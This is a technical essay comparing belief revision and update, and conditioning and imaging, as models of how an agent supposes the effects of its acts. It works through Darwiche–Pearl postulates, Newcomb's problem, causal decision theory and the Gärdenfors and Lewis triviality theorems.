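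No choice of ordering avoids this mistake, and natural, restrained and lexicographic revision all lead to it because they satisfy C2. C2 gives the right answer for reports. Someone who hears that the valve is open, and then hears on better authority that it is closed, should stop expecting a wet floor, because the first report was probably false. But in the plan, the valve really would be open for a minute, and closing it wouldn't dry the floor. An agent that obeys C2 will always predict that an act followed by its reversal has no lasting effect, whether the act is opening a valve, breaking a seal or driving to the shops.

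C3 and C4 also fail for some acts. Suppose a lamp is off and a button toggles it. If someone first lights the lamp by other means and then presses the button, the lamp goes off. But because pressing the button alone would turn the lamp on, C3 requires the agent to believe that it is on after both acts, and C4 requires the agent at least not to believe that it is off.

As with single acts, dating the sentences removes the contradiction. "The valve is open at noon" and "the valve is closed at one" are compatible, so C2 no longer applies to them. But an agent that dates every sentence can suppose the whole plan at once, as one long conjunction, so it doesn't need a theory of repeated revision. It needs an ordering that already reflects how each step affects the next, and C1 to C4 do not provide one.

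Other acts wipe out information instead of leaving traces. If a coin lies heads up and the agent plans to toss it, heads and tails should be equally plausible afterwards. Liberatore (2025) proves in *Iterated belief revision* that natural, restrained and lexicographic revision can never make two worlds equally plausible once they differ in plausibility. Each level of the new ordering comes from a single level of the old one, so levels can split but never merge. The same three operators can build any ordering from complete ignorance and can reverse any ordering. Some other operators do merge levels, but no revision operator can return an agent to complete ignorance if the operator always accepts the input and changes nothing when the input is a tautology.

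### Carrying the postulates over to update

Katsuno–Mendelzon update handles the valve example correctly without any new postulates, provided its orderings are sensible. Each ordering belongs to a world, not to the agent's belief state, so the agent can reuse the same orderings at every step. From "closed and dry", the nearest world with an open valve is "open and wet", and from there the nearest world with a closed valve is "closed and wet", so the plan's value is −3.

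Several researchers have nevertheless tried to extend C1–C4 to update. Fermé and Gonçalves (2023), in *On the logic of theory change iteration of KM-update*, adapted all four, along with Jin and Thielscher's extra postulate. Fang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *On the Logic of Theory Change Iteration of KM-Update, Revised*, object that this model computes the second change from the agent's initial beliefs rather than its latest ones. That would be a serious defect in a model of plans, because the second act would begin from a situation the first had already altered.

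Guan, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *An Investigation of Darwiche and Pearl's Postulates for Iterated Belief Update*, motivate the project with an example. A book, a novel and a toy are in the right zone of a table. A robot is ordered to move the book or the novel to the left zone, and the agent concludes that it will move exactly one of them. The robot is then ordered to put the novel on the left. The Katsuno–Mendelzon postulates permit the agent to no longer know where the toy is, though nobody touched it. C1 prevents this. The second order implies the first, so C1 requires the agent to believe what it would have believed after the second order alone.

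The agent gets the toy's position wrong because of its ordering around the world where only the book is on the left. In that ordering, the nearest world with the novel on the left also has the toy on the left. An agent that began in the world with only the book on the left would make the same mistake in one step, so the fault doesn't really come from repetition. A better ordering would prevent the mistake in both cases.

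Guan and colleagues found that an update operator can satisfy C3 and C4, but that C1 and C2 each conflict with the Katsuno–Mendelzon postulates. The conflict arises because C1 and C2 compare the result of one update with the result of two in sequence. The agent may consider several worlds possible before the first update and only one after it. A single update then uses several orderings, while the second update in a sequence uses only one, so the results can differ.

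Guan and colleagues also give examples in which C1 and C2 should fail. In the first, a robot puts some glasses on an empty table, and the agent expects them to be dirty. The robot then has orders to put some clean glasses there. Both kinds should now be on the table, but by C1 the agent must forget the dirty ones. In the second, which is similar to the valve example, a book and a novel may be anywhere on the table. The robot moves both to the left and then moves the novel back to the right. The book should still be on the left, but by C2 the agent no longer has any idea where it is. Guan and colleagues still see value in the postulates, since C1 and C2 exclude some bad updates as well as some good ones. For choosing acts, I think it is better to drop them and work on the orderings instead.

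### Leaving unconnected matters alone

Rohit Parikh's 1999 relevance axiom comes closer than any of these postulates to the idea that a supposition should change nothing except the act. It applies when an agent's beliefs amount to two sentences, x and y, that have no basic sentence in common. If the input uses only basic sentences from x, the agent's beliefs about everything outside the vocabulary of x must not change.

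AGM needs Parikh's axiom as a supplement. Under AGM alone, an agent that is certain the lights in rooms A and B are both off may have an ordering on which lighting room B also lights room A. Parikh's axiom rules this out. The beliefs that A's light is off and that B's light is off concern separate matters, so an input about B can't change the belief about A.

However, the axiom does not apply to the original two-room example, because the agent's belief that the lights match cannot be expressed as a pair of sentences, one about A alone and one about B alone. Preservation still leads the agent to credit the robot with lighting room A. The axiom therefore does not help when the agent's beliefs connect two facts that the act does not connect.

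The axiom also gives the wrong answer when the act does connect two facts. For the agent at the desk, "I don't press" and "the bell is silent" share no basic sentence and together settle everything, so the belief "if I press, the bell rings" adds nothing to connect them. The axiom therefore requires the bell to stay silent when the agent supposes that it presses, and pressing is worth −1, as it was under the PMA. In general, when an agent that has an opinion about everything supposes a single basic sentence, it must leave every other basic sentence as it was, so it changes the action but leaves out the action's effects.

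The axiom also conflicts with C1 to C4. The plan to light both rooms shows the conflict with C2. An agent that is certain both lights are off first supposes that only A's light is on, and then that B's light is on. By the axiom, its belief about A survives the second supposition, so it ends up believing both lights are on. But the second supposition contradicts "only A's light is on", so C2 requires the agent to believe what it would have believed if it had supposed from the start that B's light was on. In that case, the axiom implies that it would have believed A's light was still off.

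Peppas and colleagues proved in 2008 that, given AGM, the axiom is inconsistent with each of the four postulates. Their proof uses three basic sentences and an agent with an opinion on all of them. Aravanis and colleagues extended the result in 2019 to any finite number of basic sentences and any beliefs that divide into two unconnected parts. They show that the conflict arises for some starting ordering with C1, C3 and C4, and for every starting ordering with C2. Dalal's operator, which ranks worlds by how many basic sentences differ, obeys the axiom, so it violates the Darwiche–Pearl postulates. Jin and Thielscher's extra postulate and Wolfgang Spohn's rule for revising degrees of surprise violate the axiom.

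Both groups of authors regard relevance and iteration as indispensable and hope to reconcile them. For plans, the source of the conflict suggests keeping Parikh's relevance axiom and giving up C2. C2 keeps the worlds that contradict the first input in their previous order, so the agent still measures distance from where it began. Parikh's axiom applies afresh to the agent's new beliefs, so the agent measures distance from where the first act has left it, as the second step of a plan requires. For example, lexicographic revision gave the plan its correct value of 8 when the first step was "A's light is on", but if the agent describes the same step more fully as "only A's light is on", C2 applies and the value falls to −2.

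### Acts and observations in turn

Many plans involve observing the results of acts. Aaron Hunter and James Delgrande show in *Iterated Belief Change Due to Actions and Observations* that an obvious way to handle such plans, updating after each act and revising after each observation, fails even for one act followed by one observation.

Their example extends the litmus test. An agent believes it is holding white litmus paper and doesn't know whether a beaker contains an acid or a base. It dips the paper, which should turn red in an acid and blue in a base. After the update, the agent considers two worlds possible: red paper and an acid, or blue paper and a base. It then sees that the paper is still white. This contradicts both worlds, so the agent has to fall back on its ordering, and AGM permits it to conclude that it is holding white litmus paper that it has just dipped.

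That can't be right, because litmus paper doesn't stay white after dipping. The mistake would also lead to a bad decision about whether to dip again. Suppose knowing what is in the beaker has a utility of 10 for the agent, and another dip reduces its utility by 1. If the agent believes it has white litmus paper, it expects a second dip to reveal the answer and assigns it a utility of 9. But the paper is presumably ordinary, so a second dip would reveal nothing and only reduce the agent's utility by 1.

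Hunter and Delgrande's remedy is to treat the observation as news about the beginning. The agent first works out from which starting states the act would have led to what it saw. It revises its initial beliefs by that set of states, and only then updates by the act:

final beliefs = (initial beliefs ∗ states from which the act leads to the observation) ⋄ act

Dipping leaves paper white only if it isn't litmus paper. The agent therefore revises its initial beliefs to include that the paper was never litmus paper, and dipping such paper changes nothing. The agent ends up believing that it has plain white paper and still doesn't know what is in the beaker.

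For a longer sequence, the agent traces every observation back to the start in this way, revises once by all of them together, and then applies the acts in order. Because this single revision always starts from the agent's original state, the agent never needs the ordering that C1 to C4 were meant to constrain. If the observations can't all be true, it discards the less reliable ones first.

This division of labour suits decisions, but a modeler has to supply a transition system in advance, listing the states that each act leads to from each state. Hunter and Delgrande also assume that acts never fail and that nothing else changes the world. An agent that opens the valve and sees a dry floor can therefore infer that the water was off at the mains, but not that its hand slipped.

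## Conditioning and imaging: two probabilistic meanings of minimal change

The theories so far divide worlds into those an agent leaves open and those it rules out. To value the robot's trip, we had to assign the worlds probabilities ourselves and let each successor inherit them. Probability theory has its own rules for supposing a proposition, and two of them, conditioning and imaging, can each plausibly be called the smallest possible change.

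### The two rules

Conditioning on a proposition A means dropping every world where A is false and scaling up the rest until their probabilities add up to 1:

P(X | A) = P(X and A) / P(A)

Imaging, which David Lewis introduced in 1976, drops nothing. It uses Stalnaker's selection function σ, where σ(w, A) is the closest world to w in which A is true. A world where A is true keeps its probability, and the probability of any other world moves to its closest A-world. With a double bar for imaging, the probability of X becomes

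P(X ‖ A) = the sum of P(w) over all worlds w such that X is true at σ(w, A)

In the two-room example, "both on" and "both off" each have probability 0.5, and the agent supposes *b*, that B's light is on. Conditioning rules out "both off" and raises "both on" to 1, so A's light is certain to be on and the robot's trip is worth 10 − 1 = 9. Imaging leaves 0.5 on "both on" and moves the other 0.5 from "both off" to "only B on", so the probability that A's light is on stays at 0.5 and the trip is worth 5 − 1 = 4. Doing nothing is worth 5, so an agent that conditions on *b* sends the robot and an agent that images on *b* does not.

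Lewis thought that each rule is minimal in its own sense, in a passage that Eva and colleagues quote. Imaging "involves no gratuitous movement of probability from worlds to dissimilar worlds". Conditioning "does not distort the profile of probability ratios" among the worlds where A holds. The two aims conflict for the agent that was only 90% sure that the lights match:

| World | Before | After conditioning on *b* | After imaging on *b* |
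|---|---|---|---|
| Both on | 0.45 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Only B on | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Only A on | 0.05 | 0 | 0 |
| Both off | 0.45 | 0 | 0 |

Conditioning keeps "both on" nine times as probable as "only B on", as it was initially. That ratio reflects only how strongly the agent associates the two lights, which is useful for interpreting a snapshot but has no bearing on what a robot in room B can do to room A. Imaging changes the ratio but keeps the probability that A's light is on at 0.5, so the trip is still worth 4, rather than the 8 that conditioning gave.

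The figures 9 and 8 come from conditioning on the act's result. If the agent has a separate sentence for sending the robot and conditions on that sentence, it also gets 4, for the same reason that dated sentences fixed the problem with AGM revision. The choice of rule matters more when the act itself is evidence.

The choice between conditioning and imaging also matters when the agent is sure it won't perform an act A. P(A) is then 0, so the formula for conditioning divides by zero, but imaging still works. Suppose the agent at the reception desk is certain that it won't press the button and 70% sure that the button is wired to the bell. Imaging moves 0.7 to worlds where it presses and the bell rings, and 0.3 to worlds where it presses and the bell doesn't ring, so pressing is worth 7 − 1 = 6. AGM revision could only give 9, −1 or no answer. Imaging can also handle a sequence of contradictory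 suppositions. After conditioning on "the valve is open", the agent can't condition on "the valve is closed", because that now has probability 0. After imaging on the first, it can image on the second, and if the closest worlds are chosen sensibly, it correctly expects a wet floor.

### Evidential and causal expected utility

A student reasons that if he is going to pass his exam, studying is wasted effort, and that if he is going to fail, studying is wasted effort too, so he had better not study. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* uses this example to show that the probabilities in an expected utility have to depend on the act. Passing is more probable if he studies. Evidential decision theorists express the dependence by conditioning and causal decision theorists by imaging. Kocurek, in *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents*,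 writes the two theories side by side, in essentially this form:

evidential value of A = Σ P(S | A) × u(A and S)

causal value of A = Σ P(S ‖ A) × u(A and S)

Conditioning and imaging agree in the student's case because studying both indicates and causes a pass. They can differ when an act indicates something it doesn't cause.

The causal formula goes back to Stalnaker's *Letter to David Lewis*, written in May 1972 and published in 1980. Stalnaker proposed weighing each outcome by the probability of the conditional "if I did A, S would result" instead of the conditional probability of S given A. To do something only because it would be good evidence for a desirable state, he wrote, is to behave like an ostrich. His proposal amounts to imaging, because his conditional is true at a world exactly when S holds at the closest A-world, so its probability is the sum that defines P(S ‖ A). By a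 theorem of Lewis's that the next section takes up, there is no corresponding conditional whose probability matches the conditional probability.

Stalnaker's example was a man deciding whether to smoke who finds two explanations of the link with cancer equally likely. In one, a genetic disposition to cancer goes with a nervous temperament that inclines people to smoke. In the other, smoking causes cancer. To add numbers, suppose that 25% of smokers and 5% of non-smokers get cancer, and that his smoking would be no evidence for either explanation. Under conditioning, the added risk from smoking is the full difference of 20 percentage points. Under imaging, it is 20 points if smoking is the cause and none if it isn't, which averages 10. A man who would accept an extra risk of 15 points for the pleasure of smoking should smoke according to the causal theory and abstain according to the evidential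 one. Stalnaker thought the causal figure was clearly the relevant one.

Allan Gibbard and William Harper developed the proposal and published it in 1978. They called the evidential quantity an act's "value", meaning how welcome news of the act would be, and the causal quantity its "utility", meaning how well the act serves the agent's goals.

### Newcomb's problem

Newcomb's problem usually has larger prizes: $1,000 in the transparent box, and $1,000,000 in the closed or "opaque" one if the predictor expected the agent to take only that. Suppose the predictor is right 99% of the time whichever choice the agent makes. Conditioning on each act gives:

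one box: 0.99 × 1,000,000 + 0.01 × 0 = 990,000

both boxes: 0.01 × 1,001,000 + 0.99 × 1,000 = 11,000

The predictor could be far less accurate than this. Taking one box has the higher evidential value if it raises the probability of the million by more than 0.001, which it does when the predictor's accuracy exceeds 50.05%.

For imaging, let q be the agent's present probability that the opaque box is full. The predictor has already acted, so in the closest world where the agent chooses differently the box has the same contents. Supposing either act therefore leaves q alone:

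one box: q × 1,000,000

both boxes: q × 1,000,000 + 1,000

If the agent is undecided, q is 0.5, and the values of taking one box and taking both are $500,000 and $501,000. If it is nearly certain to take both boxes, q is about 0.01, and the values are about $10,000 and $11,000. Taking both boxes is worth $1,000 more in every case.

One-boxers point out that of a hundred people who take one box, about 99 go home with a million, while nearly all who take both go home with a thousand. Lewis, in *Why Ain'cha Rich?* (1981), accepts these figures but denies that they show two-boxing to be a mistake. He argues that two-boxers never had a choice about whether there was a million, because the riches were "reserved for the irrational". Following Gibbard and Harper, he concludes that if someone predicts behaviour well and rewards predicted irrationality, irrational people will get rich.

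Lewis then asks whether one-boxers must at least accept that moral, and regretfully concludes that they needn't. He imagines a predictor that instead leaves a million only for those it expects to do what the *evidential* theory calls irrational. If the irrational act were taking one box, then taking one box would be excellent evidence of a million, which would make it rational by the evidential theory. The same contradiction arises if the irrational act is taking both. If the two acts were tied, neither would be irrational, so there would never be a million. Taking both would then be better by $1,000, and the acts wouldn't be tied. Such a predictor is therefore impossible. By evidential standards, an agent can't expect to get rich by being irrational, so one-boxers can consistently treat their wealth as proof that they are right, a result Lewis calls a standoff.

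Some one-boxers think a perfect predictor would settle the matter, since the agent would be choosing between a million and a thousand. Causal theorists reply, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that even then someone who took one box would have done better by taking both. They can agree that an agent benefits from becoming a one-boxer before the prediction, because the predictor responds to that disposition and cultivating it helps cause the box to be filled. They disagree with one-boxers only about what to do once the box is closed. Stalnaker's letter adds that after taking both boxes, the agent should bet that it won't get the million, and that if it had taken one, it would have been right to bet the opposite. By choosing differently "you could have changed only the fair betting odds, not the facts". So he keeps conditioning for learning what one has done and uses the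 conditional for deciding what to do.

The causal theory has awkward cases too. One is Death in Damascus, a story from Gibbard and Harper that Kocurek retells. Death announces that he will come for you tomorrow. He goes to the city listed in his book, which reliably predicts where you will be. You can stay in Damascus and have a pleasant evening, or spend an exhausting night travelling to Aleppo. Suppose survival is worth 100, the pleasant evening is worth 1, and the book is never wrong. Your probability of staying, p, is then also your probability that Death will be in Damascus. Under imaging, staying is worth 100 × (1 − p) + 1 and fleeing is worth 100 × p. Staying looks better while p is below 0.505 and fleeing looks better above it, so the more you lean towards either act, the worse it looks. Under conditioning, staying is worth 1 and fleeing is worth 0, so you stay. Philosophers disagree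 about whether this instability is a defect in the causal theory.

Some philosophers also resist causal decision theory because they distrust causation until someone defines it in observable terms. Conditioning needs only the agent's probabilities, while imaging also needs the selection function.

### Mixtures

Imaging obeys a numerical version of Katsuno and Mendelzon's U8, by which an agent updates each open situation separately and pools the results. Take three agents, the third of whom trusts the first two equally and averages their opinions:

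| | First agent | Second agent | Third agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both on | 1 | 0.01 | 0.505 |
| Only B on | 0 | 0.09 | 0.045 |
| Both off | 0 | 0.9 | 0.45 |
| A's light is on, after conditioning on *b* | 1 | 0.1 | 0.918 |
| A's light is on, after imaging on *b* | 1 | 0.01 | 0.505 |

After imaging, the third agent's probability is still the average of the other two. After conditioning, the average of the other two is 0.55, but the third agent's probability is 0.918. The first agent was certain that B's light was on and the second gave it only a 10% chance, so conditioning raises the third agent's trust in the first from 50% to about 91%. This increase is right if a snapshot has just shown B's light on, because the snapshot is evidence for the first agent's view. But if a robot is about to turn the light on, it would come on whichever agent was right, so the third agent has no reason to trust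 the first more.

The reason lies in the formulas. The imaged probability of a proposition is a sum of the old probabilities of certain worlds, and which worlds go into the sum depends only on σ. A weighted average of two such sums is the sum of the weighted averages, so for any probability functions P and Q and any weight α between 0 and 1,

[αP + (1 − α)Q](X ‖ A) = αP(X ‖ A) + (1 − α)Q(X ‖ A)

Conditioning also divides by the probability of A, which changes the weights when P and Q give A different probabilities. Gärdenfors proved that imaging preserves mixtures, and Eva and colleagues credit the computer scientist Judea Pearl with noticing that this resembles U8. Any probability function is a mixture of functions that each assign probability 1 to a single world, weighted by the worlds' probabilities. Imaging on A moves each world's probability separately and adds up the results. An update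 also treats each world separately and combines the results, but without probabilities.

### From probabilities back to beliefs

Katsuno and Mendelzon remarked that imaging is a probabilistic version of update and conditioning a probabilistic version of revision. Many have repeated this, but Eva and colleagues knew of no systematic test, so they carried one out. Their agents again believe whatever has a probability of at least t, where t is any fixed threshold above 0.5. To suppose A, an agent conditions or images its probabilities on A and then applies the threshold again. Eva and colleagues checked the resulting beliefs against the postulates for revision and for update.

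A threshold alone gives neither theory, because the resulting beliefs may not be closed under logic or even consistent. In a fair lottery with a hundred tickets and a threshold of 0.95, the agent believes that each ticket will lose and also that one will win. If the agent's beliefs are consistent and closed under logic, and the threshold t is at most about 0.618, conditioning satisfies all eight AGM postulates. The earlier result about Preservation covered the first six, and Eva and colleagues extended it to the last two. To see where 0.618 comes from, suppose the agent believes X and hasn't ruled out A.

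1. It can't believe "either not A, or not X", because together with X that would rule out A. So P(A and X) is greater than 1 − t.
2. If it believes A, it also believes "A and X", and conditioning on A can't bring X below the threshold. If it doesn't believe A, then P(A) is less than t.
3. In that second case P(X | A), which is P(A and X) divided by P(A), is greater than (1 − t)/t.
4. This is at least t, so that X survives, whenever t² + t ≤ 1, which means t ≤ 0.618.

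The match with AGM is rather narrow, since 0.618 is a low bar for belief and closure under logic is a high one. (At a threshold of 1 the match is also complete.)

Without further conditions, imaging can violate the update postulates U2, U6 and U8. Eva and colleagues add Stalnaker's conditional to the language, so that the agent believes "if A were true, X would be true" exactly when P(X ‖ A) is at least t. They also require the agent's beliefs to be consistent and closed, including its beliefs about conditionals. Under that requirement, imaging satisfies every update postulate at every threshold. They call this perfect coherence and contrast it with the "vexed relationship" between conditioning and AGM.

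They also tested each operation against the other's postulates. With consistent, closed beliefs and a threshold of at most 0.618, conditioning fails only U8 of the update postulates. The three agents above show this failure at a threshold of 0.6. The first believes that both lights are on, the second that both are off, and the third that the lights match. After conditioning on *b*, the first believes "both on" and the second "only B on". Under U8, the third should leave both possibilities open, but it believes "both on". Imaging fails the AGM postulate Preservation at every threshold, even when the agent's beliefs are consistent and closed. It also fails Subexpansion, which extends Preservation to conjunctive inputs. The original agent is certain that the lights match and hasn't ruled out *b*, yet after imaging on *b* it gives "the lights match" a probability of only 0.5.

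So the two postulates that divided revision from update in the robot example also divide conditioning from imaging. This is good evidence that the disagreement isn't an accident of either formalism. In both settings, it is about whether supposing an act may change how probable the starting situations were.

### One framework for both rules

*A Unifying Framework for Probabilistic Belief Revision*, by Zhiqiang Zhuang, Delgrande and two colleagues, seems to reach the opposite conclusion, that conditioning and imaging are both AGM revision. In this framework, an agent's beliefs and inputs are both statements about probabilities, such as "the probability of *b* is 0.5". An agent needn't have a probability for everything. To revise, it finds the largest parts of its belief set that are consistent with the input, selects the best of them, keeps the beliefs that those share, and adds the input.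 Operations of this kind are exactly those that satisfy the six basic AGM postulates.

The agent that is 90% sure the lights match now receives the input "the probability of *b* is 1". It has to give up its belief that this probability is 0.5, and it can't keep all its other beliefs. If it protects statements about ratios, it keeps "both on is nine times as probable as only B on" and ends with 0.9 for "both on" and 0.1 for "only B on", as in conditioning. It may instead protect the statement that "only B on or both off" has a probability of 0.5. Since *b* is now certain, all of that 0.5 must go to "only B on", as in imaging. Zhuang and colleagues prove that their framework contains a revision for each of three rules: conditioning, imaging, and Richard Jeffrey's extension of conditioning to uncertain evidence.

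This doesn't conflict with the result that imaging violates Preservation. Here, Preservation protects statements about probabilities, and only when the input is consistent with all of them. "The probability of *b* is 1" contradicts "the probability of *b* is 0.5", so the postulate doesn't apply, even though *b* itself was an open possibility. The framework accommodates both rules by placing weaker requirements on them. It therefore permits values of 8 and 4 for the same trip, depending on which statements the agent protects, much as the entrenchment postulates permitted 9 and −1 for the same button.

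### Where the closest worlds come from

If an agent conditions, its probabilities determine the answer. Imaging also depends on a selection function, which picks the closest A-world to each world, and Zhuang and colleagues point out that there are as many forms of imaging as there are selection functions. They require only that A be true in the closest A-world, and that a world where A is already true be its own closest A-world. Eva and colleagues add a consistency condition, that if C is true in the closest A-world and A is true in the closest C-world, the two must be the same world. These conditions don't determine whether the closest world to "both off" is "only B on" or "both on". If it is "both on", imaging values the trip at 9, as revision did.

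Newcomb's problem shows how much depends on which world counts as closest. Suppose the closest world where the agent chooses differently is one that preserves whether the predictor was right. The closest one-box world to "both boxes, opaque box empty" is then "one box, opaque box full". For an undecided agent, imaging then gives an expected payoff of 990,000 for one box and 11,000 for both, the same as conditioning. This way of choosing the closest world meets all the formal conditions above.

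Ordinary English even allows this reading. *Two-boxing is irrational*, a reply to Gibbard and Harper, gives the example of someone obsessive about getting eight hours' sleep. He got up at eight, and says that if he had got up at six, he would have gone to bed at ten. Conditionals like this, which reason from a later event to an earlier one, are called backtracking conditionals. The paper allows Gibbard and Harper to stipulate that their conditionals don't backtrack. Without that stipulation, imaging wouldn't favour taking both boxes.

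Chancy acts such as tossing a coin also have no single closest world. Later versions of imaging divide a world's probability among several closest worlds, with half going to heads and half to tails for a fair coin, but someone has to supply the proportions. In *Causal decision theory* (1981), Lewis used dependency hypotheses instead of conditionals. Each hypothesis is a full account of how the things the agent cares about do and don't depend causally on its acts. The agent values an act under each hypothesis and weights the results by the hypotheses' probabilities. For example, if the agent gives the wire between the rooms a probability of 0.2, sending the robot is worth 0.2 × 9 + 0.8 × 4 = 5, the same as doing nothing, and at any higher probability sending it is better. Listwa (2018), in *The faulty signal problem*, objects that Lewis still relies on conditioning, which treats the agent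 as a producer of evidence, and argues that a properly causal theory needs Jordan Howard Sobel's version of imaging.

Both versions need the same causal information, which Lewis's puts in the hypotheses and imaging puts in σ. Kment makes this requirement explicit in *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination*, where the worlds that count for an act are those that match the actual world in every fact the decision doesn't causally affect. Gallow similarly argues in *Decision and Foreknowledge* that some supposed problems for causal decision theory are really problems for theories of subjunctive supposition. By Kment's standard, "only B on" is the right successor to "both off" when no wire connects the rooms, because the robot then has no effect on A's light. Neither the agent's probabilities nor the imaging formula contains that fact about the wiring, though a causal graph could.

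## What the theorems of Gärdenfors and Lewis rule out

An agent that works out what would follow from an act may want to keep the answer as a belief. If it believed "if I press the button, the bell will ring", it could reason from this sentence, be more or less sure of it, or learn it from an engineer, and it wouldn't have to suppose the press afresh each time. The obvious rule for forming such beliefs is the procedure that Stalnaker developed from Ramsey's remark, which philosophers call the Ramsey test. With p ⇒ q for "if p, then q", Gärdenfors's version is:

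p ⇒ q ∈ K exactly when q ∈ K ∗ p

With the live-button ordering, the agent at the reception desk revises by "I press" and then believes that the bell rings. The test therefore adds "if I press, the bell rings" to the agent's belief set, which also contains its beliefs about the desk. Gärdenfors proved in 1986 that AGM revision and this test are incompatible. Lewis had proved a similar result about conditional probabilities ten years earlier.

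### Monotonicity

Suppose K′ contains everything in K and perhaps more, and that the agent with beliefs K would believe q after revising by p.

1. By the Ramsey test, p ⇒ q is in K.
2. Since K′ contains everything in K, p ⇒ q is in K′ too.
3. By the test again, q is in K′ ∗ p.

This works for every q, so K′ ∗ p contains everything in K ∗ p. The principle that K ∗ p ⊆ K′ ∗ p whenever K ⊆ K′ is called monotonicity. If one agent believes everything another does, it must still do so after both make the same change. More beliefs leave fewer worlds open, so the inclusion is reversed for worlds. If one agent's open worlds are all among another's, they must still be after both make the change.

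People don't seem to treat conditionals like this. Lindström, in *The Ramsey Test and the Indexicality of Conditionals*, imagines someone who accepts that if there is a storm tomorrow, the old oak will still stand. If she then learns that the oak has termites, she will probably drop the conditional, even though the news contradicts none of her factual beliefs and she keeps them all.

### Three worlds and a contradiction

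Ismail's *A Reason Maintenance Perspective on Relevant Ramsey Conditionals* shows the conflict with a case based on Darwiche and Pearl's murder suspects. Only John and Mary could have committed the murder, so there are three possible worlds. Both did it in world 1, only John did in world 2, and only Mary did in world 3. One detective has proof against John and another has proof against Mary. Both report to a supervisor, who believes them. All three then suppose that John and Mary did not both do it, which is true in worlds 2 and 3.

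| | Open worlds before | Open worlds after revising by {2, 3} |
|---|---|---|
| First detective | {1, 2} | {2} |
| Second detective | {1, 3} | {3} |
| Supervisor | {1} | Inside both {2} and {3} |

1. The first detective has not ruled out world 2, so the supposition is consistent with his beliefs. Preservation keeps him inside {1, 2} and Success puts him inside {2, 3}. Only world 2 is left, and he concludes that John acted alone.
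2. By the same reasoning, the second detective ends with world 3 and concludes that Mary acted alone.
3. The supervisor believes everything that either detective believes. By monotonicity, his open worlds after the revision must lie inside {2} and also inside {3}.
4. No world is in both, so the supervisor has no open worlds left, which means that he believes a contradiction. But there is nothing contradictory about the supposition, so Consistency forbids this.

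According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Logic of Conditionals*, the general theorem covers any agent that leaves open three mutually exclusive possibilities. Such an agent could come to share the beliefs of either detective, or of the supervisor, by learning something consistent with its current beliefs. Logicians call the result a triviality theorem because the Ramsey test and AGM revision are compatible only for agents with almost nothing to be unsure about.

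Without Consistency, an agent could simply add p to its beliefs even when it has ruled p out, and the material conditional would pass the Ramsey test. But the supervisor would then accept every conditional that begins "if they did not both do it", a familiar problem with material conditionals. Gärdenfors therefore presented his theorem as a choice between Preservation and the Ramsey test.

### Why update escapes

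Katsuno–Mendelzon update satisfies monotonicity because U8 requires the agent to change each open world separately and pool the results. If every world open to one agent is also open to a second, then after the same update the first agent can't reach a world that the second doesn't. Update also lacks Preservation, so the first two steps of the proof fail.

An example with two lights in place of the suspects shows how it works. Both lights are on in world 1, only A's is on in world 2 and only B's is on in world 3. A robot has been ordered to make sure that exactly one light is on. In world 1 it might turn off either light, so world 1 leads to worlds 2 and 3. In the other two worlds it has nothing to do. An agent that knows A's light is on but has no idea about B's starts with {1, 2} and ends with {2, 3}. An agent that knows only that B's light is on, and an agent that knows both are on, also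 end with {2, 3}, so there is no contradiction. Preservation forbids the first agent from giving up its belief that A's light is on, but the agent is right to give it up, because the robot may have turned that light off. The first detective, however, would be foolish to disregard his proof against John because he heard that there was only one murderer.

Anyone who wants to keep both the Ramsey test and conditionals that are ordinary propositions has to change beliefs world by world, as update does. Suppose that p ⇒ q is an ordinary proposition, true at some worlds and false at the rest, and that any set of worlds can be somebody's belief set. For an agent that is certain of a single world w, the Ramsey test makes p ⇒ q true at w exactly when q holds in every world the agent leaves open after changing its beliefs by p (the successors of w). An agent with several open worlds believes p ⇒ q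 exactly when it is true at each of them. By the Ramsey test again, that agent must believe q after the change exactly when q holds in all the successors of all its open worlds, which is U8.

Several logicians have accepted this and paired the test with update instead of revision. In *The Ramsey Test as an inference rule*, Crocco and Herzig add belief change to the language as an operator, like "and" or "not". The test then becomes a pair of inference rules, one for each direction.

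The drawback is that believing a conditional outright becomes very demanding. If the woman with the oak changes her beliefs world by world, she can believe that the oak would survive a storm only if it would survive in every world she considers possible. She must therefore already have ruled out termites bad enough to bring it down, and few people are that certain. Probabilities reduce the problem, since she can be 95% sure of the conditional and lower the figure when she hears about the termites.

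### Lewis's proof

The probabilistic hope was that a conditional would be exactly as probable as its then-clause is given its if-clause. Stalnaker (1970), in *Probability and Conditionals*, is the source of this thesis:

P(A ⇒ X) = P(X | A), whenever P(A) is above zero

If it were true, an evidential decision theorist could store a conditional for each pair of act and outcome, and the probabilities of these conditionals would be the weights her theory needs.

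Lewis assumed that the thesis holds for every probability function a rational agent might have, and that learning something by conditioning always leads from one such function to another. Take any A and X for which "A and X" and "A and not X" both have some probability. By the ordinary rules of probability,

P(A ⇒ X) = P(A ⇒ X | X) × P(X) + P(A ⇒ X | ¬X) × P(¬X)

An agent that has learned X also obeys the thesis. For that agent, the conditional is as probable as X is given A and X, which is 1. For an agent that has learned ¬X, it is as probable as X is given A and ¬X, which is 0. So the equation reduces to

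P(A ⇒ X) = 1 × P(X) + 0 × P(¬X) = P(X)

The thesis also makes P(A ⇒ X) equal to P(X | A), so P(X | A) = P(X), which means A and X are independent. In the fire-alarm example, "if the alarm goes off, Bob hears it" would need a probability of both 0.95, the probability that Bob hears the alarm given that it goes off, and 0.155, the probability that he hears it at all. An agent could avoid the contradiction only if no act it considered were evidence for or against any outcome it was unsure about, and then it would have nothing to deliberate about.

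Suppose again that there are three worlds, each with probability 1/3. The probability of world 1 given "world 1 or world 2" is 1/2. But a proposition here is a set of worlds, so its probability can only be 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1, and no proposition has a probability equal to that conditional probability. Alan Hájek generalized this result in 1989 to any finite set of at least three worlds with positive probability. His argument needs no assumption about learning.

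One can repair the example by splitting world 3 into halves and letting "if 1 or 2, then 1" be true in world 1 and in one of the halves. Its probability is then 1/3 + 1/6 = 1/2, as the thesis requires. Pruss (2019), in *Conditionals and Conditional Probabilities*, proves more generally that any probability space can be extended to one with a conditional that matches the conditional probabilities. But learning breaks the match. If the agent finds out that world 1 is not actual, the probability of world 1 given "1 or 2" falls to 0, while the half-world where the conditional is true now has a probability of 1/4, so the agent needs a different proposition to restore the match.

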